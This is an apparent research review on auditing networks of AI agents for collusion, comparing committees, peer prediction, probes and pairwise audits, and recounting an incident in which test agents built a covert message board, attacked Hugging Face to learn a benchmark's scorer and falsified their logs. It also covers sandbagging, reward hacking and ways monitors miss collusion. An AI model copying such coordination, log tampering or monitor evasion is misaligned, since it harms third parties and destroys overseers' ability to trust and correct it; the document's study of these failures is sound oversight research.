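Huang and colleagues state that TRUST gives correct results with up to 30% malicious participants. This can't be true of every panel. If 30% of the people are malicious and the others err 30% of the time, each person's vote is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so adding people to a majority vote makes the panel slightly less accurate. The calculation also assumes that only human auditors can be malicious, so it doesn't cover agents that deliberately approve one another's bad work.

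TRUST pays auditors for correct votes and sometimes fines them for wrong ones. With a reward of 6, a fine of 8 and a 50% chance of a fine after a wrong vote, an honest auditor with a 30% error rate earns an average of 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3 per piece, while one that always votes wrongly loses an average of 4. But the payments require someone to know which votes were correct. If the majority decides this, an auditor that spots something the others miss may be fined.

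Splitting the record protects its owner's secrets, but it can also separate pieces of evidence of collusion, such as the new account and the change of settings. An extended version of *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adds a graph of how agents' actions affect one another, which is used to trace faults to their source. The method found the root cause in 70% of cases, compared with 54% to 63% for standard methods, and used 60% fewer tokens. Huang, Tan and colleagues also report that TRUST still works when 20% of the auditors are corrupted, a lower share than in the theoretical guarantee.

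### Drawing a small committee at random

*SolidWall* proposes having a new random committee audit each output, instead of having all the agents vote on it. In its main tests, a network of eight agents had one malicious member, and an output needed approval from three of four auditors. Each auditor returned only a yes or no, which takes much less computation than redoing the work. With four auditors per output, 100 agents producing one output each would need 400 votes instead of 9,900. The system draws the committee using a random number that no agent can predict or control, so an attacker doesn't know in advance which auditors to corrupt.

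The tests covered networks of up to 50 agents, with up to 30% of them malicious. With 50 agents and 30% malicious, average accuracy was 77.8%, compared with 83.3% when no agent was malicious. If 15 of 50 agents are malicious, their chance of controlling a committee depends strongly on the committee's size. The table assumes that honest auditors always vote correctly.

| Committee | Approvals needed | Chance that malicious members can approve a bad output | Chance that they can block a good one |
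|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 7.5% | 35% |
| 13 | 9 | 0.08% | 33% |

A larger committee is much better at stopping bad outputs, but hardly better at preventing obstruction. Malicious auditors can make agents repeat work by rejecting it, even when they can't get anything harmful approved.

The committee added about 35% to the running time, while BlockAgent, a defence in which agents debate over several rounds, added 68%. On one set of questions, accuracy under attack averaged 87% with the committee and 82% with a central defence. The difference is only weak evidence against central auditing, because the central defence came from a 2023 paper on judge models.

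*SolidWall* also reports more than 80% recovery in every configuration, but this result depends on how recovery is defined. On mathematics questions in a fully connected network, agents that received biased messages regained only 45% of their lost accuracy.

### Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

Peer prediction doesn't ask anyone whether an answer is correct. It uses a supervising model to measure whether one agent's answer makes another agent's answer easier to predict. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, calculate the score of agent s from agent t's answer like this:

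Score = log Pr(A_t | A_s) − log Pr(A_t)

Pr(A_t) is the probability the supervising model assigns to t's answer before seeing s's answer, and Pr(A_t | A_s) is the probability afterwards. If s's answer raises the probability from 10% to 40%, s scores log 4, or about 1.4. If s's answer lowers the probability from 10% to 5%, s scores about −0.7. The final score is the average over all the other agents' answers.

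Honest, informative answers should score well because they help predict what other honest agents say. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all agents and supervising models share the same background beliefs, no agent can gain by being the only one to lie.

They tested the method with a supervising model of only 135 million parameters. It scored answers from four copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, one of which had been instructed to deceive. The researchers then took an 8-billion-parameter model that they had trained to give deceptive answers and retrained it to prefer high-scoring ones. This restored most of the accuracy lost in the deceptive training and worked better than training on the verdicts of an ordinary 7-billion-parameter judge.

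The number of comparisons is still quadratic. With n agents and m supervising models, there are n²m rounds, or 10,000 for 100 agents and one supervising model. But each round can take very little computation. If a round covers two logs of 10,000 tokens each, the total is 200 million tokens. A model with 0.135 billion parameters can read these with roughly the computation a 32-billion-parameter model needs to read 840,000 tokens, which is less than the larger model would need to read every log once. This assumes that such a small model can use logs of that length, and the tests used answers of only 300 to 1,000 words.

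The method also requires agents to answer the same question, whereas agents in a network usually have different jobs. Like TVD-MI, it can reward a shared mistake, such as when both writers use the wrong currency. It worked well in mathematics, where scores correlated with accuracy across topics at 0.80, but in general knowledge the correlation was −0.56.

Collusion remains an open problem for peer prediction. With a 7-billion-parameter supervising model and four agents, deceptive agents scored better than honest ones once they made up half the group. With a 0.36-billion-parameter supervising model, honest agents still scored better when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

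### Shared errors and cover-ups

The main objection to mutual auditing is that agents may miss the same things, especially if they run on the same model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models acting as judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same provider or family. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is judging marks the wrong answer as correct.

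Shared errors greatly reduce the value of extra votes. If any two auditors' errors have correlation ρ, then k auditors are worth about this many independent ones:

Effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that a panel of 32 models was worth only about two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.48 in this formula. Five auditors with that correlation would be worth 1.7 votes, so adding 27 more would hardly help. The models in the study judged how one sentence relates to another, so the correlation may be different for agents' logs. Still, the guarantees of TRUST and SolidWall assume that errors are independent.

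One reply is to use different models. Li and colleagues found that in panels of five or seven models, replacing at most two top models with lower-ranked ones raised their measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and slightly improved accuracy. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge from different vendors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) adds that methods for estimating errors without known answers usually assume that models err independently, so they fail when models share errors. An overseer therefore needs some cases with known answers to find out how much the auditors' errors overlap.

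Auditors can also differ in what they know even if they run on the same model. All the agents in each POIROT test used one model, and the basic form still beat a single evaluator using that model. In the trading network with DeepSeek, no agent's own votes were exactly right more than 8% of the time under the full protocol, but the combined result was right 67% of the time. The agents' different views of the work evidently helped, as long as they voted before reading one another's opinions. Different views don't help when the mistake is in a document that every agent relies on, such as the planner's brief.

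Random assignment protects against deliberate cover-ups better than using different models does. If a writer has one accomplice among 99 possible reviewers, the chance that five randomly chosen reviewers include the accomplice is about 5%, and even then four others will read the log. If one objection is enough to trigger a further check, the accomplice can't block that check, though dishonest reviewers can cause false alarms. The four honest reviewers still have to recognise the harm, and the writer's log alone may not show it.

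There is little direct evidence on cover-ups. *SolidWall* lists collusion between workers and auditors among the attacks it studies but does not report results for it separately.

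## Whether more audit calls give better detection

Each extra audit call may catch collusion, but it may also raise a false alarm. Supporters of central auditing expect the extra calls to improve detection, while supporters of selective auditing expect fewer, better-chosen calls to do about as well. Developers of probes and graph detectors look for a different kind of signal. Arithmetic settles part of this disagreement, because collusion between two particular agents is much rarer than misbehaviour in a single log.

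### False alarms over many pairs

If two of 100 agents collude, a pairwise audit examines one guilty pair and 4,949 harmless ones. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it flags about 50 harmless pairs. With 1,200 agents, it flags about 7,200. An auditor that recognises 80% of guilty pairs will probably flag the real one too, but someone has to check the flags to find it. At 20 minutes per flag, checking them all takes about 17 hours for the smaller network and 2,400 hours for the larger, which is more than a year's work for one person.

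The same auditor would be useful on single logs. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe overselling of success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding-agent sessions, and severe evasion of monitoring in around 2%. For either behaviour, the auditor would flag about 222 sessions, and 138 of those flags (62%) would be real cases, compared with fewer than 2% of flags in the pairwise audit of 100 agents.

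*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes this problem with 21 automated evaluators at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for education. Once real failures had become rare, a 1% false-alarm rate was enough to overwhelm the analysts who reviewed the alarms.

False alarms may also cluster around a single agent. If an honest agent has an odd-looking log, all 99 of its pairs could trigger flags. An overseer who groups flags by agent can dismiss these in one review, so 50 false alarms may take much less than 17 hours to review. But a colluding agent can produce the same pattern, so the overseer still has to read the log before dismissing the group.

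A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also catches less collusion. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, the strongest probe caught 86% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate and 70% at 0.1%. Another probe, trained to recognise agents' decisions, caught 45% and 24% at the same two rates. These rates are for whole group discussions. A pairwise auditor with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would still flag about five harmless pairs among 100 agents and 720 among 1,200.

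To expect only one false alarm per audit, the overseer needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.02% for 100 agents and 0.00014% for 1,200. Such low rates are hard to confirm. If an auditor raises no false alarms on 15,000 independent harmless pairs, its true rate is below 0.02% with 95% confidence, but confirming the rate for 1,200 agents would take more than two million pairs. The false-alarm rate at a given threshold may also change when the agents' task changes. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* reports that when a probe was moved between committee votes and code review, a nominal 1% rate became 2.5% in one direction and 4% in the other. For 100 agents, that would mean 124 or 198 false alarms instead of 50.

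### Repeated calls and shared errors

An overseer can try to remove false alarms by rechecking flagged pairs and keeping only those the auditor flags every time. This adds few calls because most pairs pass the first check. In the pairwise audit of 100 agents, a second check of every flagged pair adds only about 50 calls to 4,950. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* likewise recommends that panels of judges stop at the first passing verdict, so they need close to one call on ordinary traffic.

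How well this works depends on whether the auditor repeats its mistakes. The table is for a hypothetical auditor with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. In the last column, half of the false alarms are assumed to come from pairs that the auditor wrongly flags every time.

| Flags required | Chance of catching the guilty pair, independent errors | False alarms among 1,200 agents, independent errors | False alarms among 1,200 agents, half of them shared |
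|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 7,200 | 7,200 |
| 2 | 64% | 72 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 51% | 0.7 | 3,600 |

If the checks' errors are independent, three checks nearly eliminate false alarms but miss almost half of the collusion. The number of false alarms stops falling after the second check if the errors are shared, however many more checks the overseer runs.

A judge can also miss the same fault on repeated calls. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter model judge each record three times and took the majority verdict, which tripled the running time without a measurable gain. The judge was looking for invented promises in a customer-support agent's replies, and the majority vote missed 42 of 50. In 32 of those cases, none of the three answers had flagged the fault. Flagging a record when at least one answer did so would have raised detection from 16% to 36%, but it would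 also have raised false alarms from one to two in 100 clean runs.

Different models seem to share fewer false alarms. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) compares five models that searched computer activity records for attacks. In one comparison, two models shared one of the 37 distinct false alarms, and no three models shared any. Requiring two models to agree would have removed the other 36. The study does not compare misses in the same way, because a model that reports nothing suspicious produces little output to compare. Requiring agreement is therefore a promising way to filter out false alarms, but it can't recover collusion that the first auditor missed.

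Training an auditor on more examples may not solve this either. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of models that watch for misbehaviour, reports that training a small model on 153,581 examples of known misbehaviour improved it mainly on similar cases. The paper also finds that auditors that miss less misbehaviour tend to raise more false alarms.

### What each call can see

An audit call can help only if the text the auditor reads contains evidence of the fault. Mohammadi tested this with a simulated customer-support desk, where a scripted agent always followed the correct procedure. Mohammadi inserted one fault into each of 300 runs, such as issuing a refund without checking the customer's eligibility, and left another 100 runs without faults. Four of the six fault types did not change the agent's final reply, so a judge that read only the customer's request and the reply could not detect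 them.

That judge nevertheless flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. It seemed to detect them because it was suspicious of many replies, including correct ones. Mohammadi exposes this with a paired measure:

Paired discrimination = flag rate on faulty runs − flag rate on the same runs without the fault

In every pair where only the hidden steps differed, the judge gave the faulty run and its clean twin the same verdict, so its paired discrimination was zero. An 8-billion-parameter judge read every step and detected 99% of all faults, but it also flagged all 100 clean runs.

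When the 14-billion-parameter model received the full record and an instruction to check each step, it flagged all 200 hidden faults and none of the 100 clean runs. With the full record but an instruction to judge only the reply, paired discrimination on these faults was 0.69 instead of 1, so the instruction mattered as well as the record.

These results favour reading more of each record, with clear instructions, over making more calls. But they come from one support desk and from faults that each broke a single rule. When a model controlled the agent instead of the script, a rule checker found problems in 13 of 60 runs, and the judge that checked each step flagged only six of those. A hundred clean runs are also too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low enough for a pairwise audit. The true rate could be as high as 3.6%, which would mean about 178 false alarms when auditing every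 pair among 100 agents.

Some evidence, like that of the dormant account, is spread over several records. Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that judges who read one record at a time miss such failures, and that simply giving an auditing agent a large collection of records does not scale. Both points support reading a few related records together.

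Reading other agents' messages can also distort a judge's verdict. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had an agent answer a question, showed it the views of six simulated peers, and let it answer again. Judges then rated the second answer twice, once with the peers' messages and once without. Because the answer was the same, any systematic difference between the ratings came from the judge.

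On TruthfulQA, one of six judges gave higher ratings when it saw that all the peers were right and lower ratings when it saw that all were wrong. Four judges did the opposite, and one hardly reacted. The judges also agreed poorly when they saw no peer messages, with an agreement score of 0.235 across three benchmarks (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

In a pairwise audit of 100 agents, the auditor reads each log next to 99 different ones. If the neighbouring log affects the score, the top pair may score high because of that effect rather than collusion. An overseer could have the auditor also score each log alone, then check how much the score changes when the second log is added. This would need only 100 extra calls.

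A trusted reference helped the judges far more than another opinion would have. Guerra and colleagues asked them to rate answers already known to be right or wrong. The judges gave a high rating to 73.3% of the right answers when they had no correct answer to compare against, and to 97.5% when they had one. For the software team's currency mistake, the customer's original price list would therefore be a better addition to the prompt than a second agent's log. This is evidence for reading less material and choosing it more carefully, though the judges were mostly small models and the peers only stated answers.

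An auditor sometimes does better when part of the record is removed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. An auditor that read this reasoning flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning persuaded it that they were harmless. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. METR's investigators noticed that one of their AI reviewers was similarly ready to accept an agent's point of view.

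Removing the reasoning doesn't always help. In another incident, the same auditor would probably have missed the attack if the model had not described the harm in its reasoning. An overseer with money for two calls could show the auditor the record once with the reasoning and once without. These calls would be less likely to share errors than two calls on the same text, but flagging a record when either call detects a problem would also increase false alarms.

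### Auditors tested on logs with human labels

Hall and Thompson provide the most direct test of one model auditing another. People had labelled some of METR's logs for misbehaviour, and five models acted as auditors: GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano from METR's original test, and GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Hall and Thompson added a second set of logs, in which agents took risky actions for real users.

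OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, reports detection rates of 98% for GPT-5 on reward hacking and 71% to 81% for sandbagging. The sandbagging figures may not carry over to agents that underperform without being told to. In most of these cases, researchers had told the model to sabotage a task and then edited those instructions out of its written reasoning.

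The summary also gives 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. If the false-alarm rate is 5%, as in Hall and Thompson's main results, those false alarms come from 60,000 harmless logs, so roughly 3% of all logs would have to be harmful. With one guilty pair among 4,950, a 5% rate produces nearly 250 false alarms for at most one catch.

Hall and Thompson's results support reading every log once with a capable auditor, especially to estimate how common misbehaviour is. They don't support checking every pair, and even the estimate becomes unreliable when harm is rare. If 2% of cases are harmful, an auditor with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate flags 2.6% of cases, which is close enough to the true share that an overseer who knows both rates can correct it. If one pair in 4,950 is guilty, the same auditor flags 1.02% of pairs, about 50 times the true share. To correct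 that figure, the overseer would have to know the false-alarm rate to within about a hundredth of a percentage point. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives a similar warning about content moderation, where a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false when 0.1% of items break the rules.

### Whether other signals do better

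A small classifier can outperform a language-model judge when both may flag only a few cases. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies agents that announce success after failing a task. When each method flagged 10% of the records, a small trained classifier found 72% of these false successes, and the strongest judge found 13%. Random flagging would have found about 10%, so the judge was barely better than chance. The classifier took about a millisecond per record, and the judge took four seconds.

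This strongly supports using a different kind of signal, at least for failures that have labelled examples. But half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, so someone still has to check them. The two methods caught partly different cases, and a weighted combination improved the AUROC slightly, from 0.834 to 0.855.

The evidence is less encouraging for collusion. The probes tested on NARCBench looked nearly perfect, but Mohsin and Rahman show in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* that three features of such tests can inflate the results. In their experiments, groups of three to eight agents discussed a choice between two options for four rounds and then voted. Colluders had secret instructions to push for the worse option.

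Schemes are easier to detect after the vote, because a successful one leaves votes for the worse option in the record. A rule that flags any group with such a vote reached an AUROC of 0.990 without using a model, but it could detect nothing before the vote. The AUROC of two language-model judges also fell from 0.97 to 0.67 when they had to decide before the vote.

In earlier tests, every colluder had a secret instruction and no honest agent did, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction instead of the decision to collude. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and a note saying they had decided to refuse. A probe trained by the NARCBench method could not separate colluders from these refusers (AUROC 0.46). Their reconstruction of another detector, AcMAS, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

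A new probe, trained with refusers and other honest look-alikes among its harmless examples, separated colluders from refusers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. Its AUROC fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages from the context and kept only the agents' public messages, which shows that the probe had relied mostly on the prompt.

In 57% of the collusion attempts, no colluder argued for the worse option in public before the vote. A classifier that knew every agent's public position in every round caught only 5% of attempts. A probe can therefore outperform a text auditor because it has access to hidden information, not because the auditor reads poorly.

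The table gives the share of attempts that each detector caught before the vote, when the harmless groups included honest look-alikes.

| Detector | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier using public positions | 5% | – |
| Probe trained by the NARCBench method | 6% | – |
| Best language-model judge | 25% | – |
| Probe trained on agents' own choices | 45% | 24% |
| Probe trained with look-alikes | 86% | 70% |

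Mohsin and Rahman describe the classifier of public positions as an upper bound for readers of the public record. It can't be a bound on everything a text auditor might notice, because one of their judges caught five times as many attempts as the classifier did. That judge may have picked up on tone or hedging. Mohsin and Rahman did not test the largest commercial models.

One experiment tested whether activations contain any trace of the decision itself by giving agents the same instruction and letting each choose whether to join the collusion. A probe trained on those choices still separated colluders from refusers after the instruction was removed, with an AUROC of 0.73. Training it on more examples did not make it a better monitor. Another experiment trained the collusive goal into the model's weights, so that no prompt mentioned it. The look-alike probe ranked these agents almost perfectly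 (AUROC 0.995), but its 1% threshold produced false alarms in 21% to 28% of honest runs.

Probes are therefore most useful where the overseer cannot see the instruction, for example because an attacker has hidden it in an agent's input. An overseer who can read prompts and private messages may do better by analyzing the text. On transcripts from another study, in which agents colluded openly without being instructed to, Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than chance, while a simple classifier that counted words reached 0.89.

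### A comparison at equal token budgets

None of these studies compares auditing methods at equal token use as the network grows. The AgentsNet tests of BRA-Audit come closest, but the defences used very different numbers of tokens and the networks were small.

A fair test would give every method the same number of tokens per agent, counting the auditor's reasoning and any reviews by the agents themselves, and would convert the compute used by probes into tokens. A budget for reading each agent's 10,000-token log five times would be 5 million tokens for 100 agents and 60 million for 1,200.

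| Use of the budget | Pairs covered, 100 agents | Pairs covered, 1,200 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Separate calls on random pairs | 5% | 0.4% |
| Calls that each read ten logs | At most 45% | At most 3.8% |
| Calls on single logs | None, but every log five times | None, but every log five times |

Each collusive run should be paired with a run in which the same agents do the same work honestly, so that testers can subtract the flag rate on harmless runs, as Mohammadi did. Other runs should contain agents that coordinate for legitimate reasons or refuse an invitation to collude. Testers should withhold the coalition's size and channel from the methods. Because a pairwise audit produces many more verdicts than an audit of single logs, testers should allow each method the same number of false alarms per network, not the same rate per verdict.

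Such a test is large but feasible. Telling a 60% detection rate from a 70% one takes about 350 collusive runs per method if each method gets its own runs. At the budget above, auditing those runs would take 1.75 billion tokens per method for 100 agents and 21 billion for 1,200. Running all the methods on the same networks would require fewer runs.

The ranking would still depend on the kind of collusion in the test. If the scheme is usually visible in one agent's log, checking each log separately should keep working as the network grows, because it covers every log and raises fewer false alarms than auditing pairs. If the evidence is split between two ordinary-looking logs, only a method that reads them together can find it, and the coverage of both pair calls and ten-log calls falls by more than 90% as the network grows from 100 to 1,200 agents. The testers would therefore have to report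 results for the two kinds separately, since nobody yet knows how common each is in real networks.

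## What audit budgets allow in practice

The best documented example of what a large audit budget allows is an investigation of a real network of about 1,200 agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, then sent three people to OpenAI to find out what the agents had done and why. Nobody has yet compared auditing methods at equal budgets on a network of that size.

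### The Hugging Face investigation

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the attack began. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they had to break into a program through one particular weakness. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them and meant each to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, the internal service from which they installed software.

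About 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked.

The investigators spent six days on site and used about $400,000 in model credits, which OpenAI provided free. They took no payment. OpenAI invited them back twice, each time with a higher limit on tokens per minute.

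| Visit | Logs available | Tokens per minute | How many logs they searched for each behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | 80, later about 285 | 40 million | 10 to 30 |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 180 million | All |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 400 million | All |

The token limit mattered because most logs were very long, often many millions of tokens. If they averaged 5 million tokens, reading all 1,300 logs once would take 6.5 billion tokens. Reading them twelve times would take about 33 hours under the first limit and just over three hours under the last.

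### How people and AI reviewers divided the work

The investigators could not read the logs themselves. At 250 tokens a minute, a person would need 333 hours to read a single log of 5 million tokens. They delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and the work went through these stages:

1. OpenAI selected most of the logs with a text search. It looked for the message board's location in Artifactory followed by "zz", the letters with which agents began their messages. This found 1,196 logs.
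2. The investigators used text patterns to sort the board's 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files. The rest included about 63,000 separate messages.
3. GPT-5.6 Sol went through every log in sections, looking for one kind of behaviour at a time, such as attacking Hugging Face or tampering with records. It listed the most relevant entries, explained them, and rated each from 1 to 5. The investigators ran twelve of these sweeps.
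4. For each sweep, an AI reviewer read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, searched the logs they came from, and wrote up its conclusions.
5. The investigators read the write-ups and checked some findings against the logs. They also read many of the board's messages and excerpts from many logs, most of which the AI reviewers had picked out.

None of these stages needed a call for each pair of agents. If each log had ten sections, the twelve sweeps would take 156,000 calls, and doubling the number of agents would double that figure.

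The investigators still found out which agents had influenced which. For each section of an agent's log, they had GPT-5.6 Sol list the five most important messages the agent wrote and the ten most important it read. They then matched the messages written in one log with those read in another. This gave them a database of about 110,000 messages with their context, which is more than the board held, probably because the database included failed posts and some duplicates.

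Orders could be traced through several agents. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received assignments that originated with a single coordinator. Such tracing is a cheap alternative to a pairwise audit, but only where an overseer can recover the messages agents send each other.

### What the investigators sampled and checked

One of the smallest checks was the most useful. On the second visit, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI reviewer look for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the reviewer could trace only three of those to the 285 logs. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 such messages, estimated that the logs contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and then put together the larger set of logs.

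With 1,300 logs, the same test found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the likely agent behind another six. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their logs were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. That conclusion is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports, because one miss in 100 is compatible with a true share as low as about 95%. But a hundred searches were enough to show that most of the attack was missing from the first set of logs, and searching that set further could not have recovered it.

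The investigators also had to estimate when each action took place, because the logs contained only approximate start and end times. They based their estimates on moments when an agent happened to see a clock. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and predicted each from the others. The median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

Checking a sweep's results by hand was practical when it returned few cases. One sweep for agents that had considered warning a human about what was happening returned ten cases, three to six of which were genuine. None of those agents warned anyone.

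Other sweeps missed important behaviour. Some agents had learned to make their logs show a different command from the one they had run, and an early sweep for deception didn't detect this. A later sweep for tampering led to 96 logs with false entries, about 7% of the total, but it still missed some known cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. The false entries that the investigators found were small, obvious tests. But an overseer who assumes that logs are accurate could still be misled, because comparing two logs won't reveal an action that neither records.

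### Where the AI reviewers went wrong

The AI reviewers often accepted the point of view of the agent whose log they were reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, and described the change as a temporary diagnostic test. The reviewer's account did not make clear that the agent's actions were malicious and deceptive. A second reviewer suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the agent had approval from other agents on the message board.

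A second opinion from the same model made the account less accurate here. This is only one case, but it fits the experiments in which repeated calls to one model repeated its mistakes.

Other mistakes were more ordinary. One reviewer left a large amount of data out of a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of logs. The investigators took some time to notice such errors and expect that others remain.

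The reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, also had a conflict of interest, because it was the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which it lied to them, but they couldn't rule this out. They worried that reading so many logs of agents cooperating against the rules might make it more inclined to do the same.

The investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI reviewers' errors, but they also say the investigation would have been infeasible in the time available without AI. For a network of this size, the realistic alternative to an unreliable AI auditor may be to leave most of the logs unread.

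### What stayed unexamined

The AI reviewers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the investigators could use. Two of the twelve sweeps looked for large joint projects and for team structures, which makes them the closest to an audit for collusion. The investigators had no time to read and incorporate much of the findings from either of these sweeps, or from the final sweep for agents that evaded security checks.

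The investigators could not examine all the relevant material. OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June through 13 July, although agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May and broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators could not question the main model behind the attack because OpenAI had restricted access to it. Most of the logs were missing a small part of the agent's activity, and some agents had communicated through other channels.

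### What the same money would buy for pairs

Dividing $400,000 by 1,300 logs gives an average cost of about $308 per log. This covers all the work, including the analysis of the message board, not just a single reading of each log. The table applies this average to a network of 1,200 agents, which has 719,400 pairs.

| Audit of 1,200 agents | Cost |
|---|---|
| Every log, at $308 each | $370,000 |
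| Every pair, at $308 each | $221 million |
| Every pair, at one cent each | $7,200 |
| Every pair at one cent, then $308 for each of the 1% flagged | $2.2 million |

The second and third rows have the same number of pairs, so the 30,000-fold difference in cost comes entirely from how closely the auditor examines each pair. If reading costs $1 per million tokens, one cent buys 5,000 tokens from each of a pair's two logs, or 0.1% of a 5-million-token log. For $308, the auditor could read both logs in full about 30 times.

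A pairwise audit of a network this large is therefore affordable if each call reads very little, but choosing what to read is difficult. The auditor could summarise each log in 5,000 tokens and then compare the summaries. At the same price, reading every log once would cost $6,000 and comparing all the pairs would cost $7,200, or about $13,200 in total, excluding the cost of writing the summaries. The result would depend on what the summaries preserve, as it does with the vectors that some detectors compare.

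Fully investigating flagged pairs can cost much more than the first pass. The whole audit would stay within $400,000 only if the one-cent calls flagged no more than about 0.18% of pairs. Real collusion should be rarer than that in most networks, so the budget mainly limits how many false alarms the calls can raise.

### What continuous monitoring covers

The investigation came too late to prevent the attack, so the budget for monitoring agents as they work may matter more. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that before the attack the company was monitoring the chain of thought in many of its major training runs and in most internal use of coding agents, but was not monitoring the evaluations in which the attack took place. On 19 July, security software flagged unusual requests involving access rights, which led OpenAI to the agents. By then the message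 board had been running for eleven days, and Hugging Face had already announced the break-in.

OpenAI says that the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents discussed the message board openly in their reasoning. An auditor reading one log at a time could have noticed those discussions without comparing pairs.

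The claim is weaker evidence about whether the system would catch the next incident. OpenAI tested the system after the attack, when the company had already used what it learned to get better at recognising the same behaviour in old logs. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a review of millions of past runs with these improved methods. The collusion that overseers know about is also mostly the kind that leaves obvious traces. Agents that kept their plans out of their reasoning would be harder for such a system to catch.

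In August, OpenAI began requiring monitoring of all training runs and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its stronger Astra models, the requirement covers all work with tools. In October, OpenAI reported that it was monitoring every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. That statement covers fewer models than the August requirement and doesn't establish whether OpenAI also monitors every run at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. This matters because the model behind most of the attack was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

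*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that outside testers spent three weeks examining the system as it stood on 21 July and found a number of weaknesses. According to *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026), METR estimated that about 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring at that time. For agents that reached OpenAI's stronger models through its general programming interface, its estimate was 75% to 94%, with substantial uncertainty.

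Gaps in coverage affect pairs more than single agents, because auditing a pair requires both agents' logs. If each agent independently had a 75% chance of being eligible, both members of a pair would be eligible 56% of the time. If each had a 94% chance, both would be eligible 88% of the time. The true figures may be higher, since agents that work together probably often use the same system.

### Human attention as a budget

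The Hugging Face investigation ran out of human time before it ran out of money. If the three investigators each worked 12 hours a day while on site, they had 216 hours in total, which is about ten minutes per log or one second per pair of agents. Reading a thousand pages of AI analysis once, at two minutes a page, would take 33 of those hours.

Lack of attention was also a problem at OpenAI before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled an Artifactory failure in early July did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. Their repairs accidentally erased the board, the evaluations resumed, and the agents built a new one. More audit calls would not have solved this, because people had already seen the warning signs. It is an example of the scattered signals that *Keeping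 an Eye on AI* describes.

OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying security and research staff within 30 minutes after the monitoring system finds something concerning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

A rule like this works only if alerts are rare. If each alert takes 30 minutes, one person can handle 16 in an eight-hour shift. The 7,200 false alarms calculated earlier for a pairwise audit of 1,200 agents would fill 450 shifts. Every alert responders could not resolve in time would also stop legitimate work.

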